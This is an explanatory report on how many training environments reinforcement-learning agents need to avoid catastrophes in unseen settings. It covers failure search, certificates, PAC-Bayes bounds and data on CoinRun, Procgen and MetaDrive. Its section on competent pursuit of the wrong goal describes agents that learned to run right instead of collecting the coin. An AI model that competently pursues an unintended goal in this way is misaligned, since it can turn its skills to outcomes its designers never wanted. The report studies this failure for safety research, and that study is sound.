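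To search for a failure, the tester draws many starting conditions, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. Uesato and colleagues tried it on five agents in each of two tasks:

| Task and failure | Random testing, median episodes to a failure | Guided search, median episodes to a failure | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: hits a wall | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
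| Humanoid: falls over | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

A list of failures found by deliberately picking bad cases helps in repairing an agent but doesn't give its catastrophe rate. Importance sampling corrects for this selection. Suppose that 1% of levels are hard and the agent fails on a tenth of those and on no others, so its true rate is 0.1%. In 1,000 random tests, the tester would expect one failure and could easily see none or three. If half of the 1,000 tests use hard levels instead, there will be about 50 failures. Hard levels are then 50 times as common as in random testing, so the tester counts each failure as one fiftieth. The estimate is still about 1 in 1,000, but it is based on about 50 failures instead of one.

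In general, if levels naturally occur with density $p_X(x)$ and the tester draws them with density $q(x)$, the estimate is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p_X(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\, c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if test $t$ ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. Uesato and colleagues prove that the variance is smallest when $q$ is proportional to $p_X(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. A poor estimate of $f$ makes the method less efficient but does not bias the result, as long as every level on which the agent could fail keeps some chance of selection.

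That condition protects less than it seems to. If the network gives a dangerous kind of level a tiny probability, the estimate is still correct on average over many repeated evaluations, but in any one evaluation the tester will probably never draw such a level and will report too low a rate. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that learning from weaker agents is not enough if the final agent fails in quite different ways.

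A network that learns from a record of training failures may generalise poorly when the agent was trained on few environments. Uesato and colleagues drew the starting conditions in their tasks from a broad distribution. In the setup of Kenton and colleagues, the record would cover only the training rooms, so the network would have to generalise to new rooms from the same few examples as the agent. A tester could avoid this by letting weaker versions of the agent fail in a separate collection of rooms, but that requires a large supply of rooms, which could also be used to train the agent.

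### Scoring behaviour with a certificate

Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, try to get more information out of each test episode by scoring every state, rather than recording only how the episode ended. The function they use to score states is supposed to measure progress. They apply it to sequences of tasks that differ by a regular step. In one sequence, a car has to drive around an obstacle to a goal, and its starting point and the goal both move one unit to the left with each new task.

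The function, which they call a certificate, assigns a number $C(s,i)$ to each state $s$ in task $i$. It has to satisfy four conditions on a set of demonstrations:

1. It is zero or positive at every safe state along a demonstration.
2. It falls by at least a fixed amount $\varepsilon_i$ at every step until the demonstration reaches the goal.
3. Its value at the goal of one task is higher than its value at the start of the next task.
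4. It is negative at every unsafe state.

If all four conditions hold, a demonstration must reach its goal safely. The value starts at $C(s_0,i)$, falls by at least $\varepsilon_i$ per step and never drops below zero, so the demonstration must reach the goal within about $C(s_0,i)/\varepsilon_i$ steps. Unsafe states have negative values, so the demonstration can't have passed through one.

This proof covers only the demonstrations. For a new agent on a new task, Subramanian and colleagues measure the share of states at which the agent's path violates the conditions, and treat a lower share as a sign of better generalisation. This score does not guarantee safety on unseen tasks, although the word "certificate" may suggest that it does.

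The agents trained on four or five tasks and were tested on six or fifteen later ones, with ten repetitions. Some used ordinary algorithms, including PPO, and others used several algorithms designed to generalise. Agents with lower violation scores tended to solve more tasks. This is good evidence that the score tracks success, although part of the correlation is automatic because every step after a collision counts as a violation.

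Most algorithms did badly whenever the car had an obstacle to avoid, and in some runs more than 90% of the states violated the conditions. This was true even when the car's state was just two coordinates, and although the obstacle stayed in the same place in every task. Without obstacles, some of the algorithms designed to generalise had consistently few violations, but PPO did poorly whether or not there were obstacles.

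An agent that stands still violates the second condition at every step, so it can score as badly as one that drives into the obstacle. The percentage therefore mixes timeouts with catastrophes, much as return does, and a tester still has to count collisions separately. Unlike a count of failures, the score also records where on the path things began to go wrong.

The certificate also has to generalise, because it is a neural network trained on the first four or five tasks and the tester relies on its values in later tasks for which it had no demonstrations. This is plausible for a car whose starting point moves left by a regular step between tasks, but it would be much less so for lava rooms with arbitrary layouts. The method also needs demonstrations of both successful paths and paths that end in a collision. Subramanian and colleagues obtained these from a planner, and they acknowledge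 that good demonstrations may be unavailable in complex or poorly understood environments.

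## Why near-optimal training performance does not ensure safety in new environments

An agent can get a perfect score in its training rooms without learning that lava is dangerous. It only needs a route through each room that happens to avoid the lava. Many different rules produce the same routes in the training rooms, and so earn the same score, but they can lead to very different behaviour in new rooms.

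### Several rules fit the same rooms

Suppose an agent trains in a single room with red lava in the centre and learns to avoid the centre after enough bad experiences. Those experiences fit both "red cells kill" and "the centre cell kills", and more practice in the same room cannot show which is right. A second room, with lava in the top left corner and bare floor in the centre, refutes the rule about the centre but not the rule "avoid the centre in the first room and the corner in the second". A network can extend this rule to a thousand rooms by memorising what to do in each. The memorised rule does not cover room 1,001, but the network still produces a value for every action there, and those values depend on which training rooms the new picture resembles.

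A person would reject the memorised rule because it is so long, but the gridworld network that Kenton and colleagues used was less biased against such rules. It was fully connected, so red in the centre and red in the corner were different inputs with separate weights, and what the network learned about one did not automatically carry over to the other. A five-by-five grid without walls allows 80 combinations of an agent's position and a lava cell directly next to it. Ten training rooms contain at most ten lava cells, so they cover at most 39 of these combinations.

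With 1,000 rooms, each cell would contain lava about 40 times, and all 80 cases should appear. The agents still had catastrophes, so missing examples of this simple kind probably aren't the whole explanation. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* suggests another reason, which is that deep reinforcement-learning agents tend to memorise because their early targets lack structure. A DQN agent's first targets come largely from an untrained network, so the agent begins by fitting nearly arbitrary numbers.

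The agent's own routes can also create misleading correlations. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) construct a cross-shaped world with the goal in the middle. Each of the four training levels has its own background colour and starts the agent on a different arm. An agent that follows only the best routes always makes the same move against the same background, so it can go by colour and ignore its position. This fails in a level with a white background. If the agent instead visits all four arms in every level, it has to make all four moves against every background, so colour no longer predicts the right move. *Explore-Go* (2024), which presents the same training method, concludes more generally that training on more of the reachable states makes an agent less likely to exploit correlations that hold only in training.

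### When memorising pays

In the lava example, the memorised rule and the correct rule earn the same training score. Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020) prove in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that memorising can earn a higher score. They treat each training level as an "instance", a function that gives the same observations and rewards whenever the agent repeats the same sequence of actions. Even if the game involves chance, the random outcomes are fixed within each instance.

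Their example is a row of slot machines, to which this report adds numbers. One of ten machines pays out 60% of the time and the other nine pay out 30% of the time. The best general policy is to play the good machine every time, which earns an average of 0.6 per play. In a single instance, however, the result of every possible sequence of plays is fixed. At any point, the chance that at least one machine is about to pay is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.7^9$, or about 98%. An agent that replays the instance often enough can learn which machine to play at each point and earn about 0.98 per play. If it chose at random among the machines that were about to pay, its memorised choices earn only about 0.36 per play in a new instance.

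The same holds in general. The best policy for a finite set of instances can use any clue about which instance the agent is in. It does at least as well on the training set as the best policy that relies only on the true state of the game, but no better on the full distribution. Training for maximum return can therefore push an agent towards memorising the training instances.

Bertran and colleagues also bound the average gap between the value of a policy on the training instances, $V^I_\pi$, and its value on the full distribution, $V_\pi$:

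$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^I_\pi - V_\pi\right]\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2C^2}{|I|}\,\mathrm{MI}(I,\pi)}$$

Here $|I|$ is the number of training instances, $C$ is the width of the range of possible values, and $\mathrm{MI}(I,\pi)$, the mutual information, measures how much information the policy contains about the levels it trained on. (The printed bound puts the absolute value inside the average, which can't be right, because a policy chosen in advance contains no information about the levels and will still do slightly better or worse on them by luck.) In the gridworld, values run from −1 to 1, so $C$ is 2 and no gap can exceed 2. The bound passes 2 once the policy contains about 0.72 bits of information per training room. It therefore gives no guarantee for a network that has memorised one yes-or-no fact about each room, although such a network may still generalise well.

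They then trained agents on CoinRun, where the only reward was 10 for getting the coin, so an agent's average return shows what share of levels it solved. An agent trained on 500 levels solved 97.4% of them but only 74.7% of new levels. An agent with an unlimited supply of training levels solved fewer in training, 91.4%, but many more of the new levels, 90.5%.

The agent trained on a limited set of levels also reached the coin faster on those levels, by an average of 4.65 steps in episodes of about 45 to 50 steps, than the agent trained on unlimited levels. Bertran and colleagues compare the faster agent to a speed-runner, a player who has memorised a level and takes a running jump because they already know the landing place is safe. In a new level, the same jump may end in lava. An agent with a near-perfect training score could plausibly fail catastrophically in this way, but the published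 returns do not separate deaths from other failures, and the difference in speed varied widely between levels.

How much this matters for the lava rooms depends on the reward. In the Reveal setting, an agent that had memorised a room could recognise it from the visible part and head straight for the hidden goal. But the gridworld does not discount rewards, so that agent would earn the same +1 as one that searches carefully and finds the goal within fifty steps. In the CoinRun experiment of Bertran and colleagues, the discount factor was 0.99, so reaching the coin five steps later reduced its value by about 5%. Kenton and colleagues probably used a discount factor of 0.999, which would reduce the value by about 0.5% and give the agent much less incentive to reach the coin quickly.

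### Uncertainty about how to read a new room

The picture of a room in the Full setting shows exactly where the lava is, but an agent with limited training may misread it, so the lava is in effect partly hidden from the agent. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this idea by modeling a new environment as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent does not see the full state. Here, the hidden part of the state is which environment the agent is in.

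The model starts with a prior distribution over possible MDPs and updates it on the training evidence $D$. At the start of each episode, it draws one MDP $\mathcal{M}$ from the updated distribution $P(\mathcal{M} \mid D)$. The agent acts in that world until the episode ends, without being told which one it is. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP, because the uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. If the prior is right, a policy's expected return in it equals its expected return at test time:

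$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M}\mid D)}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\right]$$

The policy that maximises this average can differ from the best policy in every one of the worlds. One of their proofs uses two equally likely worlds and three actions:

| Action | Reward in world A | Reward in world B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch 1 | +1 | −2 | −0.5 |
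| Switch 2 | −2 | +1 | −0.5 |

When an agent in a room with lava cannot tell which way is safe, standing still may be its best choice. But in every training room the agent has mastered, it knows a better action than standing still, so training never gives it a reason to stand still when unsure.

The table assumes that the agent has no memory. An agent with memory could try the first switch once and learn from the reward which world it was in. Ghosh and colleagues show the value of memory with a guessing game. The agent has to name the item of clothing in a photograph, loses 1 point of reward for each wrong answer, and can keep guessing for up to 20 steps. They trained DQN on 10,000 images. The trained agent always gives the same answer to the same image, so if its first answer is wrong, all 20 are wrong. An agent that crossed off wrong answers could make at most nine mistakes, because there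 are only ten labels. Ruling out failed actions could also free a gridworld agent from a loop, but it doesn't help with lava, because the first mistake ends the episode.

Another of their proofs is more relevant to real catastrophes. Suppose an action earns 1 per step in 99% of the possible worlds and loses 100 per step in the rest. Always taking it is the best policy in 99% of worlds, but the large losses in the other 1% bring its average return down to −0.01 per step. A policy that chooses at random between this action and doing nothing loses half as much on average. In the gridworld, where the penalty for lava is only 1, even an agent that handled its uncertainty perfectly would sometimes risk entering the lava.

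The experimental evidence for this account comes from measurements of return. Ghosh and colleagues trained PPO on 50 levels of Maze, a game in which a mouse looks for cheese. The agent's return on new levels fell during training and ended below that of its initial random policy. A trained mouse may keep making the same wrong turn, while one moving at random sometimes reaches the cheese. The game has no lava, so the result supports the account of timeouts more directly than the account of catastrophes.

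The theory also doesn't specify how uncertain an agent should be after a given amount of training. The difficulty disappears if one policy is best in every world that is still possible. In the lava rooms, "go round the red cell to the goal" is such a policy for a learner that considers only short rules about colours, and a handful of rooms would be enough to identify it. A learner that also gives weight to memorised rules stays uncertain for much longer. So the difficulty is probably not a separate source of mistakes from underdetermination, but it explains why an agent that hasn't learned the right rule walks confidently into the lava when it could have stopped.

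### Actions the agent no longer tries

Once an agent has mastered its training rooms, it rarely steps into lava, so it gets little new data about lava. With 5% of its steps still random and four possible moves, it would make any particular move by chance in 1.25% of steps. If a route takes four steps and passes the lava once, one episode in 80 would end in the lava by accident. DQN drew its training batches from a memory of 10,000 steps, or about 2,500 such episodes, which would include about 30 steps into lava, spread over as many as 1,000 rooms. Earlier experiences of lava would affect the agent only through the network's weights, which training continued to adjust to fit other data.

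For most lava cells in new rooms, then, the agent extrapolates its estimate from old or scarce data. It compares four such estimates and takes the action with the highest, so one large overestimate can send it into the lava. Kenton and colleagues show one selected example, in which one of nine separately trained networks gave the highest value to a step left into lava in an unseen room. They do not report how often this happened or how wrong the estimates usually were.

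The agent's value estimates must contain large errors for it to choose the lava. Without discounting, every safe move from which the agent can still reach the goal in time is worth +1 under the best policy, and a move into the lava is worth −1. If each estimate had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the agent would choose the lava over three safe moves less than once in 20,000 choices. With a standard deviation of 1, it would do so about once in 100. If the network failed to detect the lava and valued it like ordinary floor, the agent would choose it about once in four. Judging from the size of the rewards, failure to recognise the lava is therefore probably more important here than the general bias towards overestimates that van Hasselt and colleagues described. To check this inference, one could record the estimates for moves into lava in unseen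 rooms and see whether they are scattered around −1 or close to the estimates for bare floor.

Research on exploration provides indirect evidence that untried actions matter. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used a five-by-five grid and stored the action-values in a table, so a neural network could not be to blame for poor generalisation. The agent always started in one corner during training and in another at test time, with the goal in a third. One version explored by making occasional random moves. The other preferred moves it had rarely tried, by choosing the action with the highest

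$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps so far, $N(s,a)$ is how often the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$, and $c$ sets the strength of the preference. Both versions quickly learned the best route in training. Over 100 runs, only the second reliably found the best route from the new corner.

Jiang and colleagues argue that agents in new levels of more complicated games often end up in poor positions that they rarely visited in training. A harmless mistake can then lead to a harmful one, because the agent has learned little about these positions.

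Adding more varied data can make an agent's value estimates less accurate. Weltevrede and colleagues added a small share of random steps to DQN's memory in Four Rooms, a gridworld with doorways between the rooms. Over 20 runs, training performance hardly changed and performance in new levels improved slightly, but the average error in the agent's value estimates increased. The target for each stored step uses the highest estimate at the next state, which may be for an action the agent has never tried there. Their method instead lets the agent wander at the start of each episode, then makes it solve the level from wherever it ends up. This lowered value errors and greatly improved performance in new levels.

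Neither of these gridworlds contains lava, so it is again an inference that wider exploration would reduce catastrophes, but there is some reason to expect it. A step into lava ends the episode, so its target is exactly −1 and doesn't depend on an estimate of future rewards. This makes the value of stepping into lava one of the easiest for the agent to learn, provided it keeps trying it during training, which does no harm in a simulator.

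### Dangers several steps ahead

Kenton and colleagues suspect that delayed consequences make catastrophes harder to reduce in CoinRun. As support, they point out that a catastrophe was much easier to predict one step ahead than ten. This is weak evidence, because most events are easier to predict at shorter range, whether or not agents have trouble avoiding them.

Delay could cause two problems. First, the agent has to work out which of several earlier actions led to the penalty. This makes learning harder, but agents that do well on their training levels must have largely overcome it there. Second, the agent has to recognize the danger in advance. Before it jumps, a CoinRun agent has to judge whether its speed will carry it over a gap of a certain width to a platform of a certain height. These combinations far outnumber the ways to stand next to a lava cell, so the same number of levels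 covers a smaller share of the dangerous cases. If recognition is the main problem, non-local danger makes underdetermination worse and is not really a separate cause.

A gridworld with ice could test whether non-local danger is harder to generalise about. An agent that stepped onto the ice would slide a fixed number of cells, and some slides would end in lava. The experimenter could lengthen the slide from one cell to five while keeping the algorithm, the network and the rewards the same. If non-local danger is harder, catastrophes in new rooms should become more common as the slide gets longer, even among agents that never fail in training.

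Longer slides would increase both the delay and the distance to the lava, so separating their effects would require two further versions. In one, stepping onto a marked cell next to the agent would kill it five steps later, whatever it did in the meantime. In the other, the agent would receive the penalty as soon as it stepped onto ice that led to distant lava. If only the second version produced more catastrophes than ordinary lava, the agent's difficulty would be recognising danger from a distance.

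### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can also fail in a new environment while keeping its skills. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still navigated competently to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agents ran through it all 114 times they reached it, so they had apparently learned to move right.

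Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and contrast it with failures of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Their formal definition depends on whether the agent's path is more probable for a goal-pursuing agent than for an arbitrary policy. In a small gridworld, this comparison gave a probability of over 99.9% that an agent heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and about 7% for an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed.

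Falling into lava on the way to the coin is a failure of capability by Langosco and colleagues' definition. An agent with the wrong goal may have no catastrophes, since it can run past the coin and still jump over every patch of lava. Both kinds of failure arise because more than one rule fits the training levels. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" fit them equally well, as do the two rules about lava. But Langosco and colleagues argue that the wrong goal could be more dangerous in general, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes, while an incapable one only has accidents.

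The remedies also differ. The training levels already varied widely in other ways, but placing the coin at random in just 2% of them greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that measures which usually improve generalisation can make the problem worse. If an agent plans with a model of its surroundings, improving that model helps it pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

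Rare distinguishing levels may not be enough if training optimises only average return. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the usual training on randomly varied levels with methods that choose levels by regret, the shortfall from the best possible return. In generated gridworlds, training on random levels still led to goal misgeneralisation. The regret-based methods were more robust, but they did not always find the policy they were designed to find. In the lava rooms, an agent that solved 999 rooms out of 1,000 and died in the other would have an average return only 0.002 below the maximum, so near-optimal training performance may not even rule out a catastrophe in a training room.

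### What more training environments would change

Training on more environments can reduce underdetermination, because a rule that fits all the others can fail in a new one. The CoinRun agent trained on unlimited levels performed almost as well in testing as in training. It still failed on more than 9% of new levels, so closing the generalisation gap does not by itself make an agent reliable.

Training on more environments would also reduce the number of new rooms an agent misreads. It would not teach the agent to stop when it misreads one, unless stopping was the best choice in some of the training rooms. An experimenter could add rooms where lava makes the goal unreachable, but the agent might then learn to stop only in rooms that look like those.

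Adding training rooms would hardly change the shortage of lava in the agent's recent experience. A successful agent learns to avoid lava in the new rooms too, so a memory of 10,000 steps would still contain only about 30 steps into lava, spread over more rooms. Keeping a separate memory of lava steps, or starting some episodes right beside the lava, would address this with less effort than building new rooms. For non-local dangers, covering the dangerous cases would probably take more levels than in the gridworld. For goal misgeneralisation, additional levels help only if the intended goal and the wrong one lead to different behaviour in them.

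A fairly easy way to find out which shortage matters more in the gridworld would be to retrain DQN on the same 1,000 rooms, with a tenth of the episodes starting in a cell next to the lava. If the catastrophe rate in unseen rooms fell sharply, the agents had lacked recent experience of lava. If it stayed the same, it would be better to add rooms or use a network that treats a red cell the same way wherever it appears.

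## How many training environments are needed

The number of rooms an agent needs depends on its network as well as on the world. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues compared a fully connected network, like the one in the lava gridworld, with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture and so tends to treat an object the same way wherever it appears. Their simplest maze was an empty nine-by-nine room. It contained two objects worth +1 each, a bomb and a thunderbolt worth −1 each, and a key that was worth 0.1 and ended the episode, so a perfect score was 2.1. An agent that had not taken the key after 200 steps lost 1.

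Each setting had 20 training runs with A3C, a policy-gradient algorithm that plays several copies of the game in parallel. The scores below are averages over the three agents that did best in training.

| Training mazes | Training score, both networks | Score on new mazes, fully connected | Score on new mazes, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
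| 10,000 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

The convolutional network did better with 1,000 training mazes than the fully connected one did with 10,000. This suggests that the choice of network caused some of the catastrophes in the lava gridworld, and that training on a thousand rooms might have prevented more of them with a different network. Agents needed more training mazes when the mazes were harder. In 13-by-13 mazes with tunnel-like corridors, they needed more than 1,000 before their scores on new mazes came close to their scores on the training mazes.

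These scores are total rewards rounded to one decimal place, so an agent that scores 2.1 could still have hit a bomb in up to one maze out of twenty.

### Curves that measure reward

The original CoinRun experiments in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* used PPO and two convolutional networks, a small one with three layers and a deeper one. The researchers repeated everything five times with fresh training sets and measured each result over 10,000 episodes. A selection of the results:

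| Training levels | Training levels solved, deeper network | New levels solved, small network | New levels solved, deeper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.8% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 70.5% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 72.5% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 78.4% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 87.6% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 90.0% | 98.3% |

The choice of network again makes a large difference. After training on 2,000 levels, the deeper network solved 90.9% of new levels, slightly more than the small network solved after training on unlimited levels.

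The benefit of each extra level also shrinks as the number of levels grows. Increasing the training levels from 100 to 4,000 cut the deeper network's failure rate on new levels from 33.4% to 4.1%. An unlimited supply, in practice about two million different levels, cut it only to 1.7%. An agent that dies can't collect the coin, so the average catastrophe rate of the agent trained on the unlimited supply was at most 1.7% in those tests. The true rate may be much lower, because the published figures don't separate deaths from timeouts.

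The same paper includes a game of random mazes, from 3 to 25 cells wide, in which the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch around it. Agents needed far more training levels in this game than in CoinRun. The deeper network, with a memory component added, solved 68.1% of new mazes after training on 1,000 mazes, 87.5% after 16,000 and 97.7% after 64,000. The gap between training and test performance disappeared only at 128,000. The mazes contain nothing dangerous, so every failure was a timeout, and the catastrophe rate was zero throughout by the standard used for the lava rooms. An agent can therefore need many more environments to be useful than to be safe. In a world with easy goals and rare dangers, it could need more to be safe than to be useful.

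Training on more levels can still help even when agents score almost as well on new levels as on training levels. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins and moving monsters, agents trained on 6,400 levels scored 11.7 in training and 11.4 on new levels. Agents trained on unlimited levels scored about 16 on both.

In 2019, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* extended these curves to the 16 Procgen games. PPO agents trained for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. They overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between performance on training levels and on unseen ones. In many games, performance on the training levels also improved once the set passed a certain size. The paper attributes this to the mix of difficulties in a large set, which lets agents learn skills on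 easy levels that help with hard ones.

*Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Andres, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) plots similar curves for four tasks in MiniGrid, a gridworld with doors, keys and boxes. The agents learned partly by imitating their own best episodes, with a bonus for exploration. MiniGrid's reward for finishing shrinks from almost 1 at the start of an episode to about 0.1 near the step limit. A lower return on new levels may therefore mean only that the agent took longer to finish, so these curves are even less informative about safety than CoinRun's.

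Agents trained on only a few levels generalize poorly. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) trained agents on a version of the game Zelda. Agents trained on a single level scored close to the maximum on it, but often did worse than a random policy on new levels. Agents trained on four human-designed levels did only marginally better on new ones.

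### Curves that measure safety

In *MetaDrive*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) measured safety directly while varying the number of training scenes. Their simulator, which Tetteh and Fleming later used, assembles roads from blocks such as curves, roundabouts and intersections, and fills them with traffic. In the first experiment, an episode ended when the car reached its destination (a final reward of +10) or when it hit another vehicle or left the road (−5). Li and colleagues trained agents with PPO and with soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns action-values alongside a policy, and repeated each experiment five times.

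An agent trained on a single map did far worse on new maps than on its training map. As the number of training scenes grew, the share of unseen scenes in which the car crashed or left the road fell drastically, and with enough scenes, test performance could match training performance. The success rate also rose, so the cars did not become safer merely by standing still.

In the second experiment, the car could keep driving after a collision, and each step in collision added 1 to a separate cost. Li and colleagues trained two kinds of PPO agent, one with the cost subtracted from its reward and one with an explicit limit on its expected cost. With few training scenes, both had high costs on new maps even when their training costs were low. More varied scenes reduced the problem. The lava rooms showed the same pattern in a simpler environment. The driving results show that a safety constraint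 satisfied in training may not hold elsewhere.

The safety results are published only as curves, without a table of values. They indicate whether the crash rate rises or falls as training scenes are added, but not how many scenes would bring it below 1%.

All of these curves date from 2018 to 2023 and describe particular networks in particular games, so they don't show how many environments a new task requires. Unlike a curve, theory can offer a guarantee for untested environments and explain what the required number depends on.

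### A guarantee from the training environments

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, adapted a guarantee from supervised learning to robots that have to work in new environments. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct": the guarantee holds with high probability, and it allows some error. It applies to a policy with a random element. Before each episode, the robot draws the parameters of its policy, such as the weights of its network, from a probability distribution $P$. The theorem is

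$$C_{\mathcal{D}}(P) \le C_S(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln\!\left(2\sqrt{N}/\delta\right)}{2N}}$$

and its terms are as follows:

- $C_{\mathcal{D}}(P)$ is the expected cost in a new environment drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The cost of an episode must lie between 0 and 1. If a catastrophe costs 1 and everything else costs 0, this is the catastrophe rate.
- $C_S(P)$ is the average cost in the training environments.
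- $N$ is the number of training environments, which must be independent random draws from $\mathcal{D}$.
- $P_0$ is the prior, a distribution over policies that the designer fixes before seeing any of the training environments.
- $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved the policy away from the prior.
- $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails because the training environments happened to be unrepresentative.

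Suppose a trained agent causes no catastrophes in its 1,000 training environments, the divergence is 20, and the designer wants 99% confidence ($\delta = 0.01$). The logarithm is then about 8.75, and the square root is $\sqrt{28.75/2000}$, or about 0.12. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the catastrophe rate is at most about 12%, which is too weak a guarantee to be much use.

The square root is a simplification that makes the bound easier to minimise during training. When catastrophes are rare, the original form is much tighter:

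$$\mathrm{KL}\big(C_S(P)\,\|\,C_{\mathcal{D}}(P)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln\!\left(2\sqrt{N}/\delta\right)}{N}$$

The left-hand side compares a coin that lands on "catastrophe" at the training rate with one that does so at the true rate, $C_{\mathcal{D}}$. If the training rate is zero, the left-hand side equals $-\ln(1 - C_{\mathcal{D}})$. In the example, the true rate is then at most $1 - e^{-0.02875}$, or about 2.8%. If the agent had a catastrophe in 1% of its training environments, the upper limit on the true rate would rise to about 5.5%.

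With a clean training record, the designer would need about 2,900 environments to lower the limit to 1% and about 30,000 to lower it to 0.1%. The simplified form gives a much higher figure for the 1% limit, about 156,000.

### The divergence is the weak point

The divergence of 20 in these calculations is an assumption, and the number of environments needed depends heavily on it. If the prior gives equal weight to a finite list of policies and training selects one of them, the divergence is the natural logarithm of the length of the list. A divergence of 20 corresponds to choosing one policy from a list of about 485 million, which is far fewer than the number of possible settings of a neural network.

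Suppose instead that the prior is a bell curve over each weight of the network, and that training shifts the centre of each curve by a seventh of its standard deviation without changing its width. Each weight then adds about 0.01 to the divergence. The network in the lava gridworld had nearly 200,000 weights between its three layers, so the total divergence would be about 2,000. With 1,000 training rooms and no catastrophes in training, the theorem would guarantee only that the catastrophe rate was below 87%.

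Majumdar and colleagues deal with this by training the policy to minimise the bound itself, so the policy moves away from the prior only where the improvement in cost is worth it. With 1,000 simulated environments, they could guarantee that a ground robot would cross, on average, at least 87.9% of new obstacle courses without a collision. For a small drone the guarantee was 88.6%, and the real drone succeeded in 18 out of 20 trials. For a robot arm that learned to grasp 2,000 objects, the guaranteed success rate was 70.6%. Obtaining such guarantees for learned policies with complicated sensors is an achievement, but a delivery company would need a much stronger guarantee than one that allows a collision on 12% of courses.

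Testing a trained agent in environments kept out of training can often provide a guarantee with fewer environments than the theorem needs. The theorem requires more environments as the divergence grows because it uses the same ones to train the agent and to evaluate it. If the agent avoids catastrophe in all of about 460 held-out environments, the designer can conclude with 99% confidence that its probability of catastrophe in a new environment is at most 1%, however large the network is. A designer with 2,900 environments could therefore train on about 2,440 and test on the rest. Neither method predicts how many training environments are needed to produce an agent that passes.

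### When the environments change

Like the bounds from clean test episodes, the theorem holds only while the distribution of environments stays the same. Suppose that one room in a thousand has an icy floor, and the agent walks into the lava in every icy room but nowhere else. Its catastrophe rate is 0.1%. A random training set of 1,000 rooms has a 37% chance of containing no icy room, so the agent may well have had no catastrophes in training. All of this is consistent with the theorem. But if half of the floors freeze in winter, the catastrophe rate rises to 50%.

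Majumdar and colleagues extend their bound to changes of limited size, measured by the divergence between the new distribution and the old. If the change favours the rooms in which the agent fails, a divergence of just 0.1 can raise the catastrophe rate from 2.8% to about 13%. A change of that size occurs when one kind of room goes from 10% of all rooms to about 26%, which could easily happen when a robot moves to a different building.

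If icy floors never occurred in the old distribution, the divergence is infinite and there is no bound. The designer also has to know the size of the change in advance, and someone who knew the new conditions that well could probably train for them.

### Without structure, no number is enough

Even when the distribution stays the same, training on many environments helps only if they have something in common that the agent can learn. For example, an agent might face rooms with 20 visible yes-or-no features, such as whether the door is open or there is a plant in the corner. Each room has a left path and a right path, one of which leads into hidden lava. There are about a million possible rooms. If a separate coin toss decided which path was safe in each one, memorising a thousand rooms would not help the agent in the others, and it would walk into the lava in about half of them.

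Now suppose that a single feature indicates the safe path in every room. For example, the left path might be safe whenever the door is open. An agent that considers only rules of this kind has 20 candidates. In a random room, a wrong feature agrees with the right one half of the time, so the probability that it agrees in all 11 of 11 rooms is one in 2,048. The chance that any of the 19 wrong features still fits after 11 rooms is below 1%. Limiting the agent to rules of this kind therefore makes 11 rooms enough in the same world where a thousand were far too few.

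In the second case, with a prior spread evenly over the 20 rules, the PAC-Bayes theorem would require about 1,200 rooms to guarantee a catastrophe rate below 1%. That many rooms is sufficient but may be a hundred times more than necessary.

Zhang and colleagues tested a case close to the coin toss. In some of their training mazes, each object's reward changed sign with probability one half, so a bomb could be good in one maze and bad in the next. Agents trained on 10 or 100 such mazes still scored at or near the maximum in training, because they could memorise which objects were good in each maze. On ordinary new mazes, they scored between −0.6 and −0.4. Agents trained on 10,000 mazes still scored only −0.1.

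### What structure buys

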